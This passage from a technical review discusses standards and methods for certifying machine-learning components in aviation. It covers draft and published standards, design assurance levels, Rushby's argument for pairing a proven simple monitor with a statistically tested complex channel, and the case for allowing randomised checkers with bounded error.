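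- **ED-324/ARP6983.** This joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.
- **ISO/IEC 24029-2.** This international standard, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 of the series, a more general overview, also covers statistical and empirical methods.

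Regulators have accepted statistical evidence mainly where the consequences of failure are less severe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and that the first version of ED-324 covers only levels C and D. The FAA has already agreed on a way to certify one small network at level D, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision.

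Research has begun on systems at level A, the highest level. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a hypothetical one that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Their FAA-sponsored report presents a structured argument that the system's intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety. Tambon and colleagues warned in 2021 that using such arguments for assurance is hard to enforce because the approach has no clear checklist of criteria.

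### Combining a proof with a failure rate

Proofs and statistics can also support the same safety claim. Rushby explains how this works in designs that pair a complex channel with a simple monitor, as run-time assurance does. Suppose tests support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the complex channel. The monitor has been proved correct, but an assessor still sees a 10⁻⁴ chance that it has a fault. Even if a faulty monitor misses every problem, the complex channel and the monitor fail together with probability at most 10⁻⁸.

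Multiplying the two numbers needs justification, because three tested networks may all fail on the same foggy image. Rushby's argument avoids this problem by using the probability that the monitor is imperfect instead of its failure rate. Whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on which image arrives. The proof makes perfection plausible, and the tests only have to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, which is about the lowest rate Rushby considers feasible to establish by testing.

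Aircraft guidelines suggest that a level C channel with a level A monitor can form a level A system. This looks promising for learned components, although Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the requirements for a network simply because it is part of a larger system.

### History and the word "formal"

Deterministic verifiers dominate partly by definition. Brown and colleagues count an analysis as formal only if it is sound, which excludes any method with a chance of error before anyone compares methods. Newcomb and Ochoa's search terms similarly limited the studies in their review. The field's history is another reason. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* illustrate three classes of formal methods, namely theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. All three were developed for programs with exact rules, and the people who adapted them to neural networks kept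 the same standards of proof.

The different meanings of "deterministic" probably add to the preference for deterministic components. EUROCAE's working group describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. A designer who thinks of the network as random may want everything around it to be deterministic, although the real difficulty is that nobody can predict from the weights where it will fail.

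Verifiers are also deterministic because an exact check often takes so little computation that randomness would save almost nothing. Checking Farkas multipliers takes about as much work as reading the constraints they apply to. Shields look up an action in a table, and a proof kernel applies one fixed rule at a time. Randomised checks become attractive when an exact check means repeating a very large computation, such as a full run of a language model, and researchers have turned to interactive and zero-knowledge proofs for these cases.

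Standards could therefore allow randomised checkers without becoming noticeably less strict. They could permit an error probability of, for example, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per verdict, as long as this limit holds for every possible input and the checker's random draws are unpredictable. Freivalds' check would qualify, but sampling a network's inputs to show that it never fails would not, because no feasible number of samples can give such a limit when failures may be arbitrarily rare.
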